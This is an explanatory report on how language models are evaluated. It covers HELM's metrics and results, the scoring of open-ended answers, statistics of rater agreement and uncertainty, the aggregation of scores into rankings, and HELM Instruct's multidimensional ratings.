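# Holistic evaluation of language models and the limits of preference-based arena rankings

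## What is measured, and the main ways of measuring it

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Developers further train the models behind chatbots to follow a user's instructions, including constraints such as length or format. Evaluation measures how well a model follows instructions. Developers use it to tell whether a new version is better than the last, and buyers use it to choose between products. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

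In a holistic evaluation, researchers test models on many tasks under the same conditions, measure several qualities at once, and state what they left out. The best-known example is HELM, a project at Stanford University. In preference-based ranking, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a statistical procedure ranks the models from many such choices. Chatbot Arena, a public voting platform launched in 2023 and now called Arena, made this method famous. An arena ranking gives each model a single number, which is easier to read than a holistic evaluation's table of scores, but it is much less clear what that number measures.

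### Why open-ended answers are hard to score

When a request has one right answer, a benchmark can use exact match, which counts a response as correct if it equals the stored answer. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is scored this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone.

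A request for advice, a poem or a business plan has no stored answer to compare the response with. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, reserves the term "open-ended" for evaluations with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define.

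*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the instruction "Suggest one thing to do this weekend." Suppose the benchmark's only reference answer is "Play tennis in the park" and a model replies "Invite some friends over for dinner." Both suggestions are fine, but they have no words in common.

ROUGE, a family of metrics that dates from 2004 and was meant for summaries, scores a text by its overlap with a reference. For the variant ROUGE-L, a program finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the answer gives the precision P. Dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall R. The score combines the two:

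F = 2PR / (P + R)

The dinner invitation is a good suggestion but scores 0. Suppose another model gives the worst suggestion of the three, "Play tennis in the dark." Four of its five words match the reference in order, so P and R are both 4/5 and F is 0.8.

Other reference metrics have the same problem. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short runs of words in the answer that also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words in context, so it can give credit for a synonym. But dinner with friends does not mean the same thing as tennis, and Zhang and colleagues expect such an answer to score very low on BERTScore too.

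The obvious fix is to store more references. *RECOM* (2026) did this for questions from Reddit, with a median of 14 human replies per question, and scored each model by its best match among them. The overlap scores reliably separated genuine replies from replies paired with the wrong question, but hardly separated the models. All five models scored between 21.09% and 22.63% on BLEU-1, the variant that counts single words, and their order changed from one variant to the next.

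No single ROUGE variant is best. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes one study in which ROUGE-3, which counts runs of three words, was among the variants that tracked human judgment better for summaries of scientific articles, and another in which counting single words worked best on a different kind of data. A third study found that the variants disagreed more with one another on highly rated summaries. This is a drawback now that most models write fluently, because people care about comparisons between good answers.

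### Five ways of scoring

Automatic checks against a known answer remain useful for the parts of a request that a program can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraints, such as "write in more than 400 words". Counting the words takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but a 401-word answer passes whether or not it makes sense. Overlap metrics are a less strict version of this method that gives partial credit for resemblance to the known answer.

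When a program cannot verify an answer, someone has to read it. The rater can give an absolute rating, a score for one answer on a fixed scale. HELM Instruct rates answers from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including conciseness. An absolute rating can be interpreted without comparing models. If a model averages 4.9 out of 5 for clarity, for example, the raters see little left to improve. However, the method depends on raters agreeing on what a 4 means.

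Pairwise comparison avoids that dependence. A reader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Visitors to the Arena do this with their own prompts. The comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is on its own, so one may win even if both are bad. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a ranking doesn't show whether the leading model invents facts in 1% of its answers or in half of them.

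*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same 50 open-ended prompts. For the ratings, 25 people scored each of 15 answers per prompt, giving 18,750 judgments. For the comparisons, 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of answers per prompt, giving another 12,500. The study used this many people per item to record how opinions vary when several answers may be equally valid, which an average of two or three ratings would hide.

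Human judgment at this scale is slow and expensive, so many evaluators give the same task to a model judge, a language model that rates or compares the answers of other models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as examples. The judge receives the instruction, one or more answers and a description of what to look for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) says the judge may score answers singly, in pairs or as a list, with or without a reference answer, and may also explain its verdict. Model judges make errors of their own, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check the judge's scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

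The last method breaks one large judgment into many small ones and counts the results. In ABC-Eval, people mark specific behaviours in a conversation, such as a chatbot contradicting itself. In HealthBench, each medical conversation comes with its own list of criteria. A criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet, often with points attached. For the weekend request, the list might include "names exactly one activity" and "the activity fits into two days". Evaluators call such a list a rubric, although the Network's guidance defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, developed with experts in the subject. Small questions are easier to answer consistently than "how good is this?", but the total covers only what the people who wrote the list thought of, in the proportions they chose.

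In practice, evaluations often combine these methods. A model judge can check a response against each criterion in a rubric, and a holistic evaluation can use exact match for one task and ratings for another.

### Agreement, uncertainty and validity

When a method relies on a reader's judgment, correlation is one way to check whether another reader would have judged the same way. It describes whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means they do so perfectly, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the relation follows a straight line. Spearman's uses only the order of the scores, so it is 1 whenever both sets put the items in the same order. With either coefficient, two raters can correlate perfectly without giving equal scores, for example when one always gives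 exactly one point less than the other.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested the overlap metrics on conversation by correlating their scores with human ratings. Volunteers rated five replies to each of 40 exchanges, 20 from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum. On the Twitter data, ROUGE had a Spearman correlation of 0.12 with the human ratings, and the best metric, a version of BLEU, reached 0.36. On the technical data, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. Yet when the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good, and the metrics failed to capture that judgment. The chatbots of 2016 were primitive, but the paper's explanation, that many different replies can be reasonable, applies just as well to current models.

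Two evaluators may often disagree about single answers and still rank models in nearly the same order, because averaging over hundreds of answers cancels much of the noise in individual judgments. A high correlation between their average scores is therefore weak evidence that either evaluator is right about any particular answer.

When raters sort answers into categories, the natural statistic is the share of cases in which they agree, and it can flatter them. Suppose two people each accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10. If they decided independently, without even reading, they would still agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

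κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If the two raters agree on 88 answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Liu and colleagues dropped two of their 25 volunteers for kappa values below 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing. A low value of either statistic can mean careless raters or vague instructions, but on open-ended prompts it can also mean that people want different things.

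Even with perfect raters, a score depends on which questions the test includes. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, treats a benchmark score as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. A confidence interval expresses this noise as a range around the score. It is usually calculated from the standard error, the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. If a model passes 400 of 500 prompts, its score is 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.4/√500, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If the test were repeated many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many prompts.

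*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, offers two definitions of "true value". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval above is for generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

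Many evaluations report no confidence intervals. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) credits Chatbot Arena with popularizing confidence intervals when question-and-answer benchmarks mostly lacked them. The omission matters for rankings. When *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

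A narrow interval shows that a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result when repeated. It does not show that the measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random error, which makes results vary between repetitions, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. Scoring each answer by its word count, for example, would be perfectly reliable but a poor measure of helpfulness. Collecting more data reduces only random error, so if voters tend to favour long answers, a million votes will give a very precise measure of quality and length mixed together.

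Validity is also harder to demonstrate, because nobody has a true helpfulness score to compare with. Researchers usually rely on convergent validity, which means showing that a new measure correlates with an accepted one. For model judges the accepted measure is human judgment, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that it is a good enough standard. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries, whose raters saw five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers validated model judges against those ratings but had the judges give scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose between two summaries, and some papers changed or dropped the definition of fluency. A high correlation under these conditions is encouraging, but it is hard to say what the human and model judgments both measure.

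### Four questions for every case

For each of the ten cases below, we ask what the evaluation measures, what it costs, how stable its result is, and what can distort it.

What an evaluation measures is often less clearly defined than its name suggests. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined their subject measured something whose definition is contested, and "helpfulness" and "quality" are surely contested too. Cost, which includes raters' pay, computing and the time of the experts who write criteria, limits how many answers can be scored and therefore how narrow the confidence interval can be.

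A result may be stable when the same raters repeat the work but still change with other raters, other prompts or a later date. Readers can distort results by rewarding length or a confident tone, and so can the companies that build the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. Public votes carry the same risk once a company learns what voters like.

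## HELM: seven metrics on sixteen scenarios

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022 because nobody could compare the leading models properly. Each developer chose its own tests and ran them in its own way. Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, for example, were not tested on any of the same datasets in the papers that introduced them. In the paper of the same name, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gathered the published results for 30 models from 12 organizations and found that the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. They then ran the models on these scenarios under the same conditions, which raised the figure to 96.0%. Technical problems caused the remaining gaps. For instance, five models did not return the probabilities that some scenarios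 require.

All 30 models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. The study still matters because it shows what a broad evaluation can detect that an accuracy score misses, and how easily the evaluation's results change.

### Choosing what to measure

Most benchmarks of the time were collections of existing datasets. Liang and colleagues first listed everything one might want to test, then picked datasets. They defined a scenario as a combination of task, domain and language, where the domain specifies the kind of text, when it was written and who wrote it. One possible scenario is answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today.

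To choose tasks, the researchers went through the subject areas of a large language-processing conference and kept those that ordinary users would encounter and that an English text model could attempt. They filled the remaining six with 16 core scenarios: nine for question answering, two for information retrieval (ranking passages by how well they answer a query), two for summarization, and one each for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and a mixed group of classification tasks. To choose the seven metrics, they gathered 32 desirable properties, from accuracy to emotional intelligence, from AI conferences' calls for papers and kept those they could measure by sending a model prompts and recording what came back. This ruled out interpretability, for example, which requires access to a model's inner workings. They made an exception for the energy used in training, which some developers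 publish.

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 pairs, and the study measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six involve summarization, partly because the researchers doubted that they could alter a long article and still know what a good summary should contain. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books, which brings the total to 42.

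Because Liang and colleagues drew up the list first, they could also identify what was missing, including languages other than English, medical and financial text, customer service, and newer uses such as writing advertisements. They had no measure of user experience, or of whether a model can show where its claims come from. They also had no access to several prominent models, including Google's PaLM. For instruction following, the largest gap is conversation, which they left to separate work. Most of the core scenarios have short answers that a program can compare with a stored one, so the original HELM hardly tested open-ended requests.

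Every model had to be tested under the same conditions, which mostly meant using the same prompts. Liang and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which shows a model solved examples before the question it has to answer. A typical prompt has a line of instructions, five questions with their answers, and then the test question. The five examples stayed the same for every question in a scenario. To see how much the choice of examples mattered, they repeated each evaluation with three different sets. They used at most 1,000 test questions per scenario. They also kept the prompts simple and generic, even though more elaborate ones might have improved the results.

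### How the seven metrics work

HELM measures accuracy with a standard score suited to each task. Classification uses exact match. Many question-answering scenarios use F1, which combines precision and recall over the words an answer shares with the reference. Summarization uses ROUGE, and retrieval scores depend on how high the relevant passages rank. HELM averages each score over the test questions, which can hide very poor performance on a small group of them.

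Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7, about 700 of them should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers sort the answers by confidence and divide them into ten equal groups. For each group i they take the average confidence pᵢ and the share of correct answers aᵢ. With nᵢ answers in the group and n in total,

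ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |pᵢ − aᵢ|

A group of answers with an average confidence of 0.9 but only 70% accuracy adds 0.02 to the calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The study also reports accuracy on the 10% of questions where a model was most confident, because a model that is overconfident overall can still assign lower confidence to harder questions.

For robustness, a program makes small changes to each question that leave its meaning alone, such as typos or different capitalization. The model gets credit only for its worst result on any version, including the original. If m is the score on one version and Tⱼ(xᵢ) is version j of question i,

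Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(Tⱼ(xᵢ))

Robustness can therefore never exceed accuracy. It is also strict, since a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions is right half the time but gets both of two versions right only a quarter of the time. Two scenarios also had contrast sets, in which people had edited the questions so that the correct answer changed. These expose a model whose answers don't depend on the relevant part of the text.

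HELM measures fairness with the same worst-case calculation but makes different changes to the text. It rewrites Standard American English with features of African American English, or swaps words and names associated with gender or race. Where a dataset records who wrote a text or whom it mentions, HELM also compares accuracy between groups.

Bias concerns the text that a model writes, whether or not its answers are correct. A program counts words associated with each social group and compares their shares with an equal split. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a model's answers contain five male words and two female ones:

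½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|) ≈ 0.214

The maximum score is 1/2 with two groups and 2/3 with three. To measure stereotypes, the program repeats the count using only answers that mention a given profession, such as "mathematician", and averages the scores over many professions.

The bias metric is probably the weakest of the seven. It identifies race by surname, using lists of Asian, Hispanic and white names, with no list for Black people. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, all but three models had a racial bias score of 0.667, the maximum. A model reaches that score whenever all the listed surnames in its answers belong to one group, even if only a few appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the models rarely used the words being counted, and that the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified.

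Toxicity is the share of a model's answers that Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language, rates at least 50% likely to be toxic. The researchers knew that newer classifiers might be better, but chose one whose faults others had already studied.

Efficiency covers both training and use. Training energy is the number of processors times their average power times the training time, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads. This gives about 1,287 megawatt-hours for OpenAI's largest original GPT-3 model and roughly 33 for the much smaller GPT-J. Response times are harder to compare because a busy server may slow a reply. The study therefore estimates each model's response time without such delays and, for models whose design was public, the response time on the same optimized hardware.

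### What an accuracy score would have hidden

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), came second. An Anthropic model with a tenth as many parameters was close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to follow instructions, and Liang and colleagues took the results as a sign that such training improves a model more efficiently than adding parameters does. Models from two developers are weak evidence for this, but the suggestion has held up well.

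Accuracy, robustness and fairness tended to rise and fall together across models, with large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, TNLG v2 had the third-best accuracy, 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the questions contained typos and similar changes. The worst-case rule lowers every model's score, but the usual drop in question answering was 5 to 10 points, so the rule alone does not explain TNLG v2's loss of almost 34. This weakness matters when choosing a model for public use, because people make typos.

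Another example is CivilComments, where models decide whether an online comment is toxic. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT got 51.3% right on comments that mention Black people and 50.8% on comments that mention white people. With small changes to the text, its accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. The low robustness isn't surprising, since a coin toss gets 50%. The gap between the groups is more worrying, because it didn't appear in accuracy on the original comments.

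The relation between calibration and accuracy varied by scenario. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag were right about 81% of the time but had calibration errors of 0.29 and 0.34.

BBQ tests social bias with multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is that one cannot tell. Text-davinci-002 scored 89.5% on BBQ overall, followed by T0++ at 48.4% and TNLG v2 at 44.9%. No other model exceeded 40%. These three were also the only models whose bias on the ambiguous questions followed common stereotypes, while the other models were biased in the opposite direction.

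A buyer who looked only at accuracy would thus have picked the model with the strongest stereotypical bias. This doesn't show that better models are more prejudiced, because a model that can barely follow a question may be unable to apply a stereotype to it. BBQ offers three answers, so guessing gets about 33%, and most of the 30 models scored not far above that. When the text did contain the answer, every model leaned against the stereotypes, and the link between bias and accuracy was much less clear.

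A model's result on one kind of harm did not reliably predict its results on others either. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias. Models with higher fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they generated.

Despite its breadth, HELM still had trouble scoring longer text. On the two summarization scenarios, the automatic scores largely failed to reflect quality differences that the researchers could see.

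### How the prompt changed the scores

Liang and colleagues standardized the prompts to make the models comparable. When they also varied the prompts for some models, the scores changed so much that it became unclear what a fair comparison would be.

An evaluator can pose a multiple-choice question by showing the model all the options at once and asking for a letter, or by presenting each option separately and checking which one the model assigns the highest probability. On HellaSwag, OPT scored 79.1% with separate options, which put it among the best models, but 30.2% with all of them together, which is close to guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the joint prompt included five solved examples and the separate prompts had none. HellaSwag also consists of texts to be continued, which suits separate options.

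A fixed rule of always presenting the options separately would not help, because models differ in what suits them. A third method presents the options separately and corrects for how probable each one is on its own, so that a common phrase has no advantage. On OpenBookQA, the three methods gave these accuracies:

| Presentation of the options | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, corrected | 58.6% | 55.8% |
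| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| All together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The models are nearly equal under two of the methods and almost 40 points apart under the third. If each model is tested with the method that suits it best, the gap is 11 points. All four comparisons are defensible. Using the same method for both models can still favour one of them, and using the best method for each gives an advantage to whoever searches hardest for it.

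Prompt wording also affected scores. With one prompt format, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions from Google searches, while BLOOM, a large open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. The choice of solved examples in the prompt usually made less difference. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst of three sets of examples was below 3 points. But on NaturalQuestions, the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 depending on the set. Liang and colleagues concede that, with three sets and at most 1,000 questions, some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant.

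Developers have an interest in choosing the prompt that makes their model look best. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes such a case with MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When Google compared its Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4, it reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra using a special method in which the model reasons step by step, while GPT-4's score came from an ordinary prompt with five examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that prompt. An outside evaluator who uses one published prompt for every model prevents this kind of mismatch, even if the prompt doesn't suit every model equally well.

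### The cost, and ways to reduce it

The 2022 study took 4,939 runs, in which the models received about 17.4 million queries and processed 12.2 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Access to commercial models cost $38,001, which the providers covered with free credits. The open models used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. The full cost was higher, because the owners of models that were not publicly available paid for the runs on those models themselves.

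Cost also limited what the researchers could check. They left the commercial models out of the prompt experiments. Disinformation had no automatic metric, so they paid people $5.50 per task to rate texts, and could afford this for only six models.

A year later the group released HELM Lite, a smaller benchmark. Liang, Mai and colleagues call the original "conceptually elegant" but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite uses one set of solved examples instead of three and drops information retrieval, which was very expensive to run. It omits calibration scores because many newer commercial models do not provide probabilities. It also drops the altered questions used to measure robustness and fairness, on the grounds that these scores were closely correlated with accuracy. That is reasonable for ranking models, but without altered questions the benchmark could not have detected TNLG v2's collapse on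 NarrativeQA. These cuts made room for tests in medicine, law and translation.

HELM Lite covers only capabilities, so HELM Safety followed in November 2024 with five safety tests. One is BBQ, and another includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Together, the two benchmarks cover more subjects than the original HELM, but they no longer measure several qualities on the same task, which was the original's most distinctive feature.

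Another way to save money is to ask fewer questions and choose them better. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each question a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability of a correct answer is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and about 0.88 when ability is two units higher. A question near a model's own level is much more useful for measuring its ability than one that nearly every model gets right. If the difficulties are known, an evaluator can therefore estimate a model's ability from a small selection of questions. Because the estimate accounts for which questions each model received, models can be compared even if they take different tests. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026)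 describes several methods of this kind, including one that picks each new question to match the model's estimated ability.

However, measuring a question's difficulty normally requires answers from many models. Amortized evaluation avoids this by training a model to predict difficulty from the question's text. The training is a one-time expense, and adding new questions afterward is cheap.

The simple formula assumes that a single ability explains all the results. This fits poorly with holistic evaluation, since a model can be good at law and bad at mathematics. Evaluators can estimate a separate ability for each subject, but each estimate needs its own questions, so the evaluation can't be shortened as much.

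### Combining the scores into a ranking

HELM gave each model a table of scores, which Liang and colleagues (2022) chose not to combine into an overall score. One model is rarely better than another on everything, so an overall score depends on how the individual scores are weighted, and they did not believe that one set of weights could suit everybody. A company that wants to run a model on phones, for example, should care more about efficiency than a law firm does. Liang and colleagues did accept that single numbers are useful, as GDP is for describing an economy.

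HELM Lite does have an overall number, the mean win rate. For each scenario, one calculates the share of the other models that a given model beats, and then averages these shares over all scenarios. With M models and S scenarios,

Mean win rate = (1/S) Σ (models beaten in the scenario) / (M − 1)

Counting how often a model beats the others works even when scenarios use different scales, whereas averaging an F1 score with a translation score makes little sense. But the result depends on which other models are included, as the HELM Lite announcement acknowledges. Adding or removing a model can even reverse the order of two others.

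Suppose model A beats model B on two of three scenarios, so A has a mean win rate of 0.67 and B has 0.33. If models C and D join the comparison, both rank below A and B on the first two scenarios. On the third, B ranks first, C and D rank in the middle, and A ranks last.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, against A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
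| A, with C and D added | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, with C and D added | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |

B now leads A by 0.78 to 0.67, although neither model's scores have changed and A still beats B on two of the three scenarios. The Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below them, has the same problem. A party can exploit it by nominating extra candidates, and B's developer could similarly benefit by submitting C and D.

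Counting wins also ignores their margins. In the 2022 results, text-davinci-002 beat the next-best model by 0.4 points on HellaSwag and by more than 25 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each result counts as one win over that model.

HELM Capabilities, which CRFM released in March 2025, went back to averaging scores. Its five scenarios are general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics, IFEval's verifiable instructions, and WildBench, a set of real user requests for which model judges grade the answers. WildBench's grades run from 1 to 10, so CRFM rescales them to between 0 and 1, like the other scores, before taking the mean. Adding a model cannot change the order of two existing models under this method. CRFM also reports a mean score for its Arabic benchmark.

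The average still contains a judgment about what matters. Equal weights for five scenarios mean that mathematics counts as much as conversation. In the original HELM, equal weights would have given question answering nine sixteenths of the total because it had nine scenarios. The spread of scores also affects the ranking. If models range from 0.3 to 0.8 on one scenario and from 0.80 to 0.85 on another, the first will largely decide the ranking, whatever the official weights.

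One could instead choose the weights so that the ranking agrees with what people prefer. Gutierrez and colleagues tried this on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate public comparison run by the company Hugging Face. They had the answers of more than 4,300 models to about 21,000 questions. Their method gives each question a weight and adds up the weights of the questions that a model gets right. It then adjusts the weights until models that rank higher in preference also get higher totals. For a pair of models in which i is preferred to j, with totals sᵢ and sⱼ, the penalty to be minimized is

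log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The penalty is large when the preferred model has the lower total, and close to zero when it is well ahead.

The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking and a ranking by helpfulness was 0.33 with equal weights and 0.71 with the learned weights. The best single task reached 0.50, so much but not all of the improvement came from finding relevant questions. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. With hindsight, the researchers could find groups of around 20 models that did nearly as well, but they could not identify such a group in advance.

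The preferences in this experiment came from reward models, which predict how much a person would like an answer, rather than from human votes. The results depended heavily on which reward model the researchers used. With a different reward model for helpfulness, the correlation on the same large models rose only from 0.05 to 0.39. Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a reliable preference ranking to learn from, and that anyone who already has one may not need the benchmark.

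A deeper objection is that the learned weights can reproduce the voters' biases. If voters prefer long or confident answers, the weights will favour questions that long-winded or confident models happen to get right, yet the ranking will look like a test of knowledge and reasoning. Openly chosen weights may predict preferences less well, but readers can see them and disagree with them.

### Present status

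HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time, and outsiders can still contribute widely used models and scenarios to the software. But CRFM will not add new evaluations to the leaderboards, so anyone who wants HELM scores for a model released since then has to run the software themselves.

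Repeating HELM's results may get harder with time, because the software reaches commercial models through their providers' systems, and providers change those systems and withdraw old models. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002, the top model in 2022, in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat its runs. But Liang and colleagues published every prompt and answer from the original study, so researchers can still rescore those answers with better metrics.

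## HELM Instruct: five ratings for each answer

The original HELM hardly tested open-ended requests, so a Stanford team released HELM Instruct in February 2024. Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluation of instruction following should be open-ended (not dependent on stored answers), multidimensional (with a separate score for each quality) and absolute (with scores that are meaningful without comparing models). Voting for the better of two answers works well for open-ended requests but is neither multidimensional nor absolute.

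FLASK, a 2023 benchmark from the Korean university KAIST, gave answers separate scores before HELM Instruct did. It defined 12 skills, including factuality, readability and conciseness, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on only the few most relevant to the instruction. HELM Instruct rates every answer on the same five criteria.

### What a single vote leaves out

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes. One answer has two sentences: wash the shoes with a mild detergent and let them air dry, or use a shoe deodorizer. The other lists seven tips, including baking soda, a night in the freezer and alternating between pairs, and ends with a sentence that adds nothing.

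HELM Instruct would rate both answers on five criteria. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Understandability | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 5 |
| Mean, equal weights | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean, conciseness counted twice | 4.33 | 4.0 |

The long answer wins with equal weights, but the short one wins once conciseness has more than 4/3 the weight of each other criterion. People who vote between the answers also weigh these qualities, but they don't state their weights. A developer who sees the long answer win 60 of 100 votes can't tell whether voters like the padding or put up with it for the extra tips.

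If both answers were a point worse on every criterion, the long one would presumably still get about the same share of the votes.

Separate ratings let readers choose the weights, as the original HELM's table of scores did. But they cover only the qualities on the list. Zhang and colleagues complain that an arena ranking doesn't show how often a model invents facts, and HELM Instruct has no separate rating for factual accuracy either.

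### The 2024 study

The study used seven scenarios, four models, four evaluators and five criteria. Six scenarios came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judges the answers, and the seventh was a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as health and marketing. The researchers used at most 100 instructions per scenario. From conversation datasets they kept only the user's first message, so HELM Instruct does not test whether a model can follow a longer exchange.

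The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and a model from Cohere. Two of the evaluators were groups of paid workers, one on Amazon Mechanical Turk and one managed by the company Scale. The other two were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which therefore rated their own answers as well as those of the other models.

Each criterion came with a multiple-choice question whose options stood for scores from 1 to 5. To select workers on Mechanical Turk, the researchers gave 17 examples they had already rated to 19 people who had done well in an earlier project. They kept the 16 workers whose ratings were within one point of the researchers' more than 85% of the time. This test is fairly lenient on a five-point scale, because someone who always answers 4 is within one point of 3, 4 and 5. Workers on Scale had to pass the same test and then further hidden checks.

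Two people on each platform rated every answer. On Mechanical Turk, paying both people cost $0.76 per answer plus fees. A worker who rated one answer a minute would earn $22.80 an hour. With at most 700 instructions and four models, the Mechanical Turk ratings cost no more than about $2,100 before fees. That is cheap for a single study, but the cost adds up if a developer repeats it for every new version of a model.

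GPT-4 did best overall, with the highest average score in 10 of the 20 combinations of four evaluators and five criteria. Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. All evaluators rated many of the models close to perfect on understandability. Scores were lowest for helpfulness and conciseness.

### Why averages agree better than single ratings

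The evaluators often disagreed about individual answers. Across all criteria, the Pearson correlation between two evaluators' ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those from Mechanical Turk and at 0.56 with those from Scale. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings within each scenario, these correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90.

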